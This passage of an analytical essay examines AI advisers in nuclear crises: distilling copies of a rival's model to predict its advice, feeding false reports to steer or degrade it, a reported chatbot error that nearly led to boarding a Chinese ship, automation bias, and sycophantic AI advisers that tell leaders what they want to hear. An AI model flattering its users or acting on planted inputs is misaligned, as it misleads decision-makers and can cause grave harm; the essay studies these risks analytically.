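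Armed forces already use AI for intelligence work. According to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, US Marines on a Pacific voyage used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to possible threats. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes deals the Pentagon announced in May 2026 to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to contribute more directly to decisions about going to war, and call this "imminent and inevitable". But the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, War on the Rocks reported in August. It is not publicly known how much any head of government relies on AI advice.

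### Questioning a copy

An AI adviser built on a public model could be much easier to study than a leader who faces few crises. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that anyone with a subscription can question the public versions. A rival can also train its own model to imitate the answers, a process called distillation, and then question that model in private. Cheung writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that researchers linked to the Chinese military have published work on copying Western models.

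Elbaum worries about the United States losing its technical lead. A copy would also let a rival predict American advice if it gave similar answers to the military version, though Elbaum doesn't argue this. The planners in the strait could describe the crisis to a copy of their rival's adviser, including the letter and the submarine, and count how often it recommended withdrawal. Unlike repeated runs of an imitation leader, runs of a faithful copy would show how the real adviser behaves, because the adviser is itself a model.

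It would be hard to make the copy faithful. The Pentagon runs its own versions on closed networks, where outsiders can't query them, and Elbaum wants it to keep training them on fresh data from each region. He also estimates that companies release new models every four to six months, so a copy may be out of date. But the military versions may not differ much from the public ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior US official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Even if the official is right, the adviser's answers also depend on the secret reports and instructions its users give it, which the rival would have to guess.

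Language models are also hard to predict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a large body of research on this but adds that thorough testing can reduce the problem. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers between runs, and those in Payne's simulation sometimes badly misjudged one another. A copy of the opponent's model would therefore give planners odds rather than a single answer. Military writers still worry about being too predictable, and *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists avoiding predictable results among the unsolved problems of using AI in planning.

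The planners would also need to know how often the leader follows the advice. Suppose he follows the adviser's recommendation on a share *d* of occasions and otherwise judges for himself. If the adviser recommends withdrawal with probability *a*, and he would choose it himself with probability *b*, he withdraws with probability *da* + (1 − *d*)*b*. Suppose *b* is 0.3, and the planners find a letter that raises *a* from 0.2 to 0.8 without affecting his own judgement.

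| How often he simply follows the adviser | Chance he withdraws without the letter | Chance he withdraws with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Even a perfect copy is of little use against a leader who rarely follows the machine.

### Shaping what the adviser reads

An AI adviser can only work with the material its owner gives it, such as news, social media posts and sensor data. A rival who can influence that material may be able to influence the advice without tampering with the system. In *AI for Military Decision Making*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that deception, gaps in sensor coverage and biased social media data can significantly affect an AI system's output. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* adds that corrupt or outdated data can affect decisions about using force, even when a human is formally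 in control.

Lefebvre's controller also worked by changing the information that reached a commander. AI could make such deception more damaging because many offices may use the same system. A false report that would once have fooled one analyst could then appear in every summary, including those the offices use to check each other. But AI could also make deception harder by comparing more reports than a staff could, as Leonenko expected.

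Making an AI adviser less reliable is also easier than making it recommend a particular action. Grossman (2026), writing for the US National Defense University's press, says a military should aim for "analytic superiority", which includes degrading or denying an adversary's ability to build and use analytic models. That would confuse the adversary without steering its decisions. To steer them, the military would have to know roughly what information the adviser receives and how it weighs false material against true reports from sources the military can't influence.

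### The Chinese ship

The best-known recent case of AI misleading a military staff was an accident. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

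According to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation began, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake.

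This was an error, and nobody has reported that China or anyone else planted information to mislead the chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

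The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. The officers might have doubted the answer if they had seen it come from a chatbot, but they received it in a report whose familiar format they associated with human analysts and checked sources. They may not have particularly trusted AI, but they did not know they were relying on it.

CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that different parts of the government check AI output in different ways. More than 1.3 million US military personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Most were probably not writing intelligence reports, but with so many users, even a low rate of serious errors could produce more cases like this one.

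### How far people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, although their other instruments looked normal. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

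Chatbots may also encourage deference by writing fluently and seeming to have no stake in the answer. Erskine and Miller argue that leaders may mistake this fluency for careful reasoning and be tempted to pass responsibility for a decision to the machine, but they do not measure either effect. Voitl and Roth's *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (2026) describes a small study from January 2026 in which many people who worried about political bias in the news regarded chatbots as "neutral" and kept trusting them despite repeated factual errors.

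People who work in national security may trust AI advice less than other people do. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who took the same kind of test gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The group of professionals was small, and the advice was a number, not a persuasive written argument. But the result is evidence against assuming that officials will do whatever a computer recommends, and it suggests that their judgments can be less accurate when they distrust good advice.

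People's trust in AI advice also depends on their experience with AI. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports a complaint from several CNN sources that may fit this pattern, that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. But the sources gave no figures, and younger analysts may just use the tools more.

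A crisis could increase or reduce deference. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) review research showing that people rely on AI more under tight deadlines, and less when they have seen it make mistakes or are confident in their own judgement. A head of government in a crisis is short of time and may never have seen the adviser fail, but is also likely to be self-confident. So these findings don't give a reliable value for *d*, which may differ greatly between two leaders or between a leader and his staff.

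### Advisers that flatter

Language models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned that this posed a "severe threat" to Chinese military operations, as Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper said models may endorse blatant errors to suit a user, ignore alternatives and confirm choices the user has already made. It was concerned about sycophancy in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, which it said could lead to miscalculation and unnecessary casualties.

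Suppose the rival leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the planners are bluffing. He asks his adviser, which he believes is right 80% of the time, and it agrees with him. By Bayes' rule he should now be 86% sure. He asks again in different words, gets the same answer, treats it as an independent second opinion and becomes 96% sure. But if the adviser would have agreed with him whatever the evidence, he should still put the chance of a bluff at 60%.

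An AI adviser that flatters the leader would make it easier to keep him believing something, as the Allies wanted Germany to keep expecting a landing at Calais, but harder to change his mind. Flattery also makes a copy of the adviser less useful for prediction, because the real adviser responds to what the leader and his staff want to hear, which outsiders may not know.

The *PLA Daily* article shows that the Chinese military is aware of the risk, not that flattery has misled any of its commanders. In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, argues that AI systems trained on Iran's past behaviour helped the United States and Israel underestimate how far Iran would escalate in 2026. He thinks the systems could generate the right scenarios but gave them low confidence, so the scenarios ended up in annexes that commanders did not read. This is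 plausible, but human planners have often made the same mistake, so the outcome alone can't show that AI caused it.

### Could AI make a staff harder to deceive?

Srivatsan wants to improve the design of AI rather than reduce its use. He proposes running several independent models with different starting assumptions and calling in a human when they disagree. He would also have AI argue against the commander's preferred plan, and have commanders state in advance what evidence would prove that plan wrong.

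Suppose a false report has a 30% chance of fooling any one model. If three models fail independently, it fools all three only 2.7% of the time, and otherwise at least one detects it. If the models share a weakness half the time, so that they either all fail or all succeed, the chance of fooling all three rises to about 16%. Srivatsan likewise calls agreement between models trained on the same assumptions "an echo".

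Models from different companies may not be independent. They are trained on much of the same text, and distillation makes them more alike. Cheung cites Chinese researchers who found signs that several leading Chinese models had learned from American ones. Two governments could even be relying on AI advisers with some of the same blind spots.

More checking also means more false alarms. If each of three independent models wrongly doubts a true report 10% of the time, 27% of true reports will draw an objection from at least one model. A staff with a week to decide can investigate every objection, but one with ten minutes may start ignoring them.

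Checking the provenance of each claim, meaning where it came from, would help with a different problem. If the report on the Chinese ship had marked the cargo's identification as a chatbot's inference, its readers could have asked for the manifest before anyone launched an aircraft. Such a label takes little effort to add and works even if the reader knows nothing about AI, but it can't expose a false claim from a source that everyone trusts.

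Human review stopped the boarding, which is evidence in its favour, although the review came very late. Review can also become a formality. Srivatsan reports that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour at US Central Command during the war with Iran. One officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each.

He also blames AI trained on old data for an American strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children, but investigators seem to have found a different cause. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, they blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share information. In this account, the analyst had recorded the crucial fact, and a system that brought the note to the right person's attention might have prevented the attack.

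AI can help analysts find things they would otherwise miss. Fortune (2024) describes an early project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI-assisted analysis found twice as many suspect companies as people working alone. But the project did not measure how well the analysts resisted deception. War on the Rocks has warned that military planning systems "fail quietly", with the fault appearing only in the crisis they were meant to help with. It has called for testing them against a simulated adversary.

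A good test would give the same mixture of true and false reports to two staffs, one with AI advisers and one without. It would count how often each staff believed false reports and how often it rejected true ones, because a staff could avoid every deception by rejecting every report.

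## Two arguments from the target's suspicion

A government that rejects every report its rival might have planted is hard to deceive but also hard to reassure. This problem is the starting point for two arguments that steering would make crises less stable. In both, the target only has to fear that a rival can steer it, so the danger could arise even if AI steers leaders badly or not at all. One is about the signals rivals send each other, and the other is about a government's control over its own decisions.

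### The argument from signals

The argument has four premises:

1. Crises end when each side believes the other's threats and reassurances.
2. A government that thinks a rival can steer it has reason to discount both.
3. When it discounts an honest reassurance, its fear of attack stays as high as before.
4. A government that is frightened enough will strike first.

If all four hold, two states can end up at war although neither planned to attack.

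Suppose the rival leader in the strait thinks there is a 10% chance that the planners' government is about to attack. He is waiting for a reassuring message, such as satellite pictures of the government's bombers returning to their home bases. The message always comes if the government isn't planning an attack, but only one time in ten if it is, because recalling the bombers would usually spoil the plan. Once he has the message, he should lower his estimate to 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 1.1%.

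Now suppose he believes the planners can produce the message at will, for example by feeding false pictures to his AI adviser. The message would then arrive whether or not an attack was coming, so his estimate of the chance of attack stays at 10%. If he is willing to pre-empt at 5%, he attacks, even though nobody had planned to attack him.

Over 100 such crises, the results would be as follows.

| | He trusts the message | He thinks the planners can fake it at will |
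|---|---|---|
| No attack planned (90 crises) | He waits in all 90 | He attacks in all 90 |
| Attack planned (10 crises) | He attacks in 9 and waits in 1 | He attacks in all 10 |

Distrust lets him forestall the one attack he would otherwise have missed, at the price of 90 unnecessary wars.

His estimate was above 5% before the message arrived, so he would have attacked already if he had not been waiting for it. The danger already existed, and his suspicion kept the message from removing it. He also has to be very suspicious for the danger to remain. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the planners can fake the message at will, the message still lowers his estimate to 3%. His estimate stays above 5% only if he puts that chance at about 42% or more.

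### When rivals believe each other

It is debatable whether crises end because rivals believe each other. In October 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and weaker forces around Cuba, so Nikita Khrushchev had good reason to withdraw his missiles whether or not he trusted President John F. Kennedy. But weakness alone would not have made withdrawal safe. Khrushchev also relied on Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and on a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey, which the United States did the following spring. The premise is too strong as a claim about every crisis, but it is reasonable if it means only that threats need to come with assurances, as Schelling argued.

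Governments discounted honest reassurances long before AI. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to launch a first strike on American strategic forces at the time, although it is unclear whether the pledge covered shorter-range weapons in Europe. The pledge still met considerable scepticism, and the United States interpreted the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. The case partly supports the argument, since a largely true reassurance failed. But the Americans doubted it because of the weapons they could see, and no war followed.

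Rivals know that an attacker can easily give false assurances, so they also reassure each other with acts that an attacker would not want to imitate. In 1962 Soviet ships carried the missiles home from Cuba on open decks, where American aircraft could photograph them. AI might make it easier to fake such photographs, though not the loss of the missiles themselves, and most leaders see only photographs and summaries. But to deceive a leader this way, a rival would have to corrupt every important source. If the leader in the strait has a second, independent source as good as the first, such as an ally's satellites, he can ignore the message and still lower his estimate to 1.1%.

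A suspicious target should discount threats as well as reassurances, which partly undermines the conclusion. The leader's estimate of 10% must rest on some evidence. Suppose he normally puts the chance of attack at 2%, and reports of crews loading bombers raised it to 10%. If he suspects that the planners staged the loading to frighten him, he should move his estimate back towards 2%, which is below the level at which he would strike.

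Defenders of the argument can plausibly reply that leaders are rarely so even-handed, because ignoring a real attack does far more harm than ignoring a real offer. But a leader who does dismiss threats creates a different danger, because the other side may have to do something more drastic before he takes it seriously.

### Forged messages

Forgery gives a leader a more basic reason for doubt, because he cannot be sure who sent the message. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted Mukherjee, who said he had not made the call. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded to a fabricated news story about an Israeli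 nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

Neither hoax needed AI, but AI makes the first kind easier. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke's essay collection *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020) addresses the wider problem of how rumours and false stories online might affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. The essays rely heavily on psychology and past cases because there was little direct evidence about leaders.

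In both Pakistani cases officials believed a false message too easily, but the argument from signals is about disbelieving a true one. Experiments on the public give that argument some support. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published a test in which about 2,000 people in Britain watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain people trusted news on social media less.

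Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues later tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. Across experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the excuse won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video. So awareness of fakes does make people doubt true reports, especially written ones.

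Governments can check a message in ways the public cannot, such as calling back, asking an ally or using a dedicated line. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried text, not speech, since it opened in 1963. In May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several established news outlets repeated it. Despite such forgeries, the two sides believed each other when senior officers from their armies spoke over their own hotline, and the fighting ended afterwards.

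Such checks establish who sent a message, but not whether the sender means it. The leader in the strait may be certain that the planners sent the letter and still suspect that they chose every sentence because a model predicted it would calm him. A government about to attack would also want to calm him, so he may not trust the letter's reassurances.

### The alert of October 1969

In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, probably as a signal to steer Soviet decisions. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, trace the order to his "madman theory". Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to press North Vietnam for concessions, and hoped they would do so if they thought he might lose control of himself and use nuclear weapons.

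The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, stopped its training flights and readied more aircraft for war. An American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for North Vietnam, and in the last few days B-52s carried nuclear weapons over Alaska. The White House wanted Moscow to notice the alert without the public noticing. *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's order, called for actions that were "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening.

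Nixon's signal began to change while his own government was carrying it out. Nobody told the senior commanders its purpose. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how officials fought some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, so the details of the alert reflected the commanders' interests as much as his strategy. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the alert, the defense secretary's staff were still asking a week into it whether the Soviets were detecting it.

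The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. Burr and Kimball (2015) found nothing in Soviet memoirs to suggest that leaders knew about the alert, and concluded that it had no effect on Moscow's Vietnam policy or on Hanoi's position in the peace talks. The White House also misread the response. When the Soviet ambassador asked to see Nixon, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger hoped the request meant a "big break" on Vietnam.

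The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians could not determine the alert's purpose, even with full access to the classified record. Nixon may have been thinking of Vietnam, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. If historians can't tell which from the records, Soviet leaders had little chance of drawing the intended conclusion from bomber movements.

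The alert also carried a risk unrelated to its message. The Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise, HIGH HEELS, in which staffs would practise sending orders for nuclear war. A US intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice order while watching real bombers go on alert, which "could cause a hazardous situation". The Pentagon limited the exercise to the Washington area. Sagan and Suri (2003) concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation produced "the worst of all worlds", because it was ineffective and dangerous.

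The case is an awkward test of the argument from signals, because nothing suggests that Soviet leaders recognised an attempt to manipulate them and discounted it. They seem to have missed the signal or not known what to make of it. A better model of how they thought would not have helped Nixon much, because his own commanders altered the signal and it may never have reached the people he meant it for. The alert also did not provoke a pre-emptive strike, even though it was unexplained and ordered by a president who wanted to look irrational. That is mildly reassuring, but the two countries were not in a direct confrontation at the time.

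### How frightened a leader has to be

The last premise depends on how frightened a leader must be before he strikes first, and 5% is a very low threshold. In Schelling's model, a leader strikes first at 5% only if a successful surprise attack is worth 95% as much to him as peace. That is hard to believe of anyone facing missile submarines that would survive the attack and retaliate.

The leader in the strait waits whether or not he trusts the message, because his estimate never rises above 10% and the threshold is one half. Suspicion would matter only if he already thought war more likely than not. If he started at 60%, a trusted message would lower his estimate to 13% and a worthless one would leave it at 60%. The argument therefore applies best to states whose nuclear forces are small or easy to destroy, late in a crisis that is already going badly.

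### The argument from control

The second argument is about what a government does to protect itself from capture:

1. A government may come to fear that a rival can capture its decisions, by manipulating its leaders or by blocking and forging their orders.
2. To protect itself, it disperses its nuclear forces, delegates the authority to launch them or acts early.
3. These steps make nuclear use more likely.
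4. The rival cannot remove the fear, because it can neither reveal what it is able to do nor prove that it has given the ability up.

The Soviet Union had some grounds for such a fear. In the 1980s East German intelligence obtained documents on CANOPY WING, an alleged secret American programme to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, described CANOPY WING in a 2014 article, and Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) list its reported methods in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. American forces would short-circuit equipment with microscopic carbon fibres, destroy command bunkers with precision weapons, and block communications just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not order a counterattack. They would also use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

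The details come from East German sources. Gartzke and Lindsay call these details sketchy, though consistent with other American plans of the period. Most of the programme would have disrupted Soviet decisions rather than steered them. The forged voices come closest to steering, but their targets would have been pilots and submarine captains, not the leaders in Moscow.

Soviet leaders had grown increasingly nervous after 1979 about a surprise strike that would "decapitate" the country, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, and the KGB ran an operation called RYaN to watch for signs of one. But when the Soviet Union learned about CANOPY WING, it seems to have reacted calmly. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, think the Soviets may have repaired the weak points in their strategic forces in the mid-1980s.

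This counts against the idea that fear of capture leads to rash behaviour. A possible reply is that Soviet engineers learned from the documents what to fix, whereas a leader who only suspects that someone is steering him has nothing to fix.

### Delegating the decision to launch

Governments have delegated launch authority before, usually because they expected to have too little time. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* quotes a letter in which he told his defense secretary that he could not "overemphasize the need for the utmost discretion" in using this authority.

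Delegation makes sense if leaders fear that an enemy will kill them, cut them off or persuade them not to retaliate, but not if they fear being tricked into attacking. Suppose a false report has a 2% chance of leading any one commander to launch. If five commanders can each launch alone, and the report fools them independently, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. If two of the five have to agree, it is about 0.4%. A government that fears being steered into war should therefore keep authority at the centre, involve more people and take longer. The argument from control works only if the government fears being steered into doing nothing.

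Wargames suggest that fear of a vulnerable command system leads to delegation, but they give much less support to the claim that it leads to early action. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 580 players took part in games about cyberattacks on nuclear command. Those who learned that their own system was vulnerable were more inclined to delegate launch authority or automate it, but their fear created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. These games are the most direct evidence available, although the players were not heads of government and their lives were not at stake.

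### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. Engineers began work on Perimeter in the mid-1970s, so CANOPY WING cannot have been the original reason for it. Podvig describes how it fitted into the Soviet procedure for launching missiles:

1. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command. This opened the channels for a launch order but did not give one.
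3. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.
4. The preliminary command also empowered a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
5. Perimeter's command missiles could transmit that order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

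RAND describes the system, often called the "Dead Hand", as automated and able to launch without oversight. Podvig disagrees. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. The idea got too little support from the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet record is fragmentary, and nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. But he cites documents on this question, so his account is more convincing.

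Perimeter delegated a decision, as the argument implies, but it also made early action less necessary. Leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths could wait for proof of an attack. Podvig writes that Soviet strategic forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". Under one document's assumptions, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

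Blair (2014) takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that both superpowers had such fragile command systems that neither could safely ride out an attack before responding. His evidence is good for the United States, where secret studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. A 1981 Pentagon report quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay also found that the United States could not assure the survival of its national command. For the Soviet side, Podvig's documents deserve more weight than Blair's evidence.

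Dispersal has a similar double effect. Missiles that have left their bases are harder to destroy, so their owner has less need to fire them quickly, but the movement may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. In October 1969 the Joint Chiefs ordered the Pacific fleet to keep as many missile submarines at sea as it could. A government that did this because it feared manipulation would look much like one preparing for war.

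### Secrets that cannot deter or be given up

The Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, so Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders but could not discourage an American strike against them. Green and Long compare this kind of problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks but does not tell anyone in time.

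They explain why secret capabilities deter poorly. If a state hides the capability, the other side does not know it has anything to fear. If the state only claims to have the capability, the other side may not believe it. If the state demonstrates the capability, the other side can find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain some of its tracking ability.

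An opponent model would depend especially heavily on secrecy, because a leader who learns that someone can predict him can change his behaviour the same day. By comparison, a navy that learns its submarines can be tracked needs years to build quieter ones.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but misled them about the details. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it and the adversary may struggle to counter it. An adversary would not struggle to counter an opponent model once it was revealed.

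Green and Long write about revealing secret capabilities, but their reasoning also applies to renouncing them. Inspectors can watch a state scrap a missile, and everyone can count what is left, but a state can't convince a leader that it has deleted its model of him, because he can't rule out another copy. To show him what it had deleted, the state would have to give him its analysis of his weaknesses, along with hints about the spies and intercepts behind it.

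The official who makes the promise may not know the truth either. Green and Long write that the Pentagon restricts its most secret programmes to short lists of people, and that even officials with access to all of these programmes may not see those of the intelligence agencies. A diplomat could sincerely deny that his government has a model of the rival leader and be wrong.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a related worry about much more powerful AI. They think preventive war becomes more plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use such AI to dominate its rivals. An opponent model is a far smaller threat, so a rival would have much less reason to start a war over it. Governments have also lived for decades with secret capabilities that nobody has renounced, so although the premise is sound, it adds little danger by itself. It does make fears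 that arise for other reasons hard to remove, even if the two sides agree on limits.

### Old tricks and protected channels

Nuclear deterrence has already survived a lot of deception, and both arguments need to account for that. The superpowers lied to each other throughout the Cold War, and planners were considering forged voices 40 years ago. This record is reassuring, but it is short, includes several narrow escapes, and consists mostly of deceptions that took skilled people months to prepare. If AI lets a government tailor thousands of them at low cost, a target may have reason to doubt many more of its sources at once, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

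The two arguments apply only when the target suspects it is being steered, because steering it doesn't notice cannot alarm it. The target needs very little evidence to become suspicious. DARPA has advertised for software to model adversaries, and a CIA official has talked about the agency's AI imitations of presidents. A foreign leader could read about both and become suspicious without knowing whether either works.

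Steering or sabotage that stays hidden may be dangerous in another way. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that if one state secretly disables another's nuclear command, the victim will go on making threats it can no longer carry out, and the attacker, knowing this, will refuse to give way. They think a victim who discovered the damage might compromise instead of escalating, in which case suspicion would make war less likely.

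A more practical objection is that nuclear command has protected channels. Soviet missile crews compared the codes in a launch order with codes they already held, so a forged voice without the right codes should have failed. These protections have flaws. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that nuclear command networks need better cybersecurity as they become more digital. American warning systems have also produced false alarms of attack because of faulty components and, once, a training tape.

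Even perfect protection would cover only the order, not the intelligence reports, AI summaries and private letters that persuade a leader to give it. The channels therefore address the fear of forged commands well but do little about the fear of steering.

The broadest objection comes from the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study for NATO. It concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely. Experts at a workshop in Washington considered how to respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and rejected using a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics. They judged escalation by the choice of target, the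 damage and the casualties, not by whether AI was involved.

If the vulnerabilities are familiar, states can probably learn to live with them, as they have with cyberattacks. But the study relied on interviews, scenarios and a workshop, and the drone exercise did not test how leaders behave when they think someone is manipulating them. The Atlantic Council also found that AI leaves more room for human error and misperception, and that complex systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault.

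That last finding suggests how suspicion could start without any steering. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival tampers with a leader's AI adviser during a crisis, and that tampering always makes it fail. If the adviser fails by itself 20% of the time, a failure means tampering in about 9% of cases. If it fails by itself only 1% of the time, a failure means tampering in about 67% of cases. A more reliable adviser fails less often, but each failure is stronger evidence of tampering. To interpret a failure, the leader would need to know how often the system had failed outside crises, and to trust that nobody had been tampering with it then.

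## The argument from overconfidence in the model

A state could also start a war by trusting its own model of an opponent too much. In this argument, a confident forecast that the rival will back down makes a dangerous threat look safe. But the model is least reliable in rare, unfamiliar crises, when its owner most needs it, so sooner or later the owner threatens a rival who decides to fight.

Suppose the planners in the strait are considering using warships to force out the rival leader's ships. They gain 1 if he backs down and lose 10 if he fights. If the model puts the chance that he backs down at 95%, the expected value of pressure is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or +0.45. If the true chance is 80%, it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. Pressure has a positive expected value only when the chance is above about 91%, or above 99% if they would lose 100 in a war. An error that would hardly matter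 in a company's sales forecast could be disastrous here.

A model can be accurate for years and still make this error. Suppose an opposing leader backs down 95% of the time when he behaves as he has in the past. Suppose also a one-in-three chance that the crisis has changed him, perhaps because he expects a coup if he retreats, so that he is now as likely to fight as to back down. His true chance of backing down is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 80%. Even a one-in-eleven chance of such a change cancels the expected gain. In Payne's simulation, models made their worst forecasts when a deadline had changed an opponent in a similar way.

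Automated search can add to the error. Suppose the planners test 200 options, each of which really has an 80% chance of making the opposing leader back down. The model's forecasts are right on average, but individual forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The planners see that the highest forecast is, typically, about 94%, so they choose that option and press him. Its forecast is the highest because it has the largest upward error, and its real chance of working is still 80%. The planners could test the option again with a separate model, or lower any forecast that stands out. But how far to lower it depends on how large the model's errors usually are, and the leader has faced too few crises for the planners to estimate that.

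### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union built a computer model of its main rival in the 1970s. The model was part of RYaN, the KGB's effort to detect a surprise nuclear attack. The fullest account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret US report declassified in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

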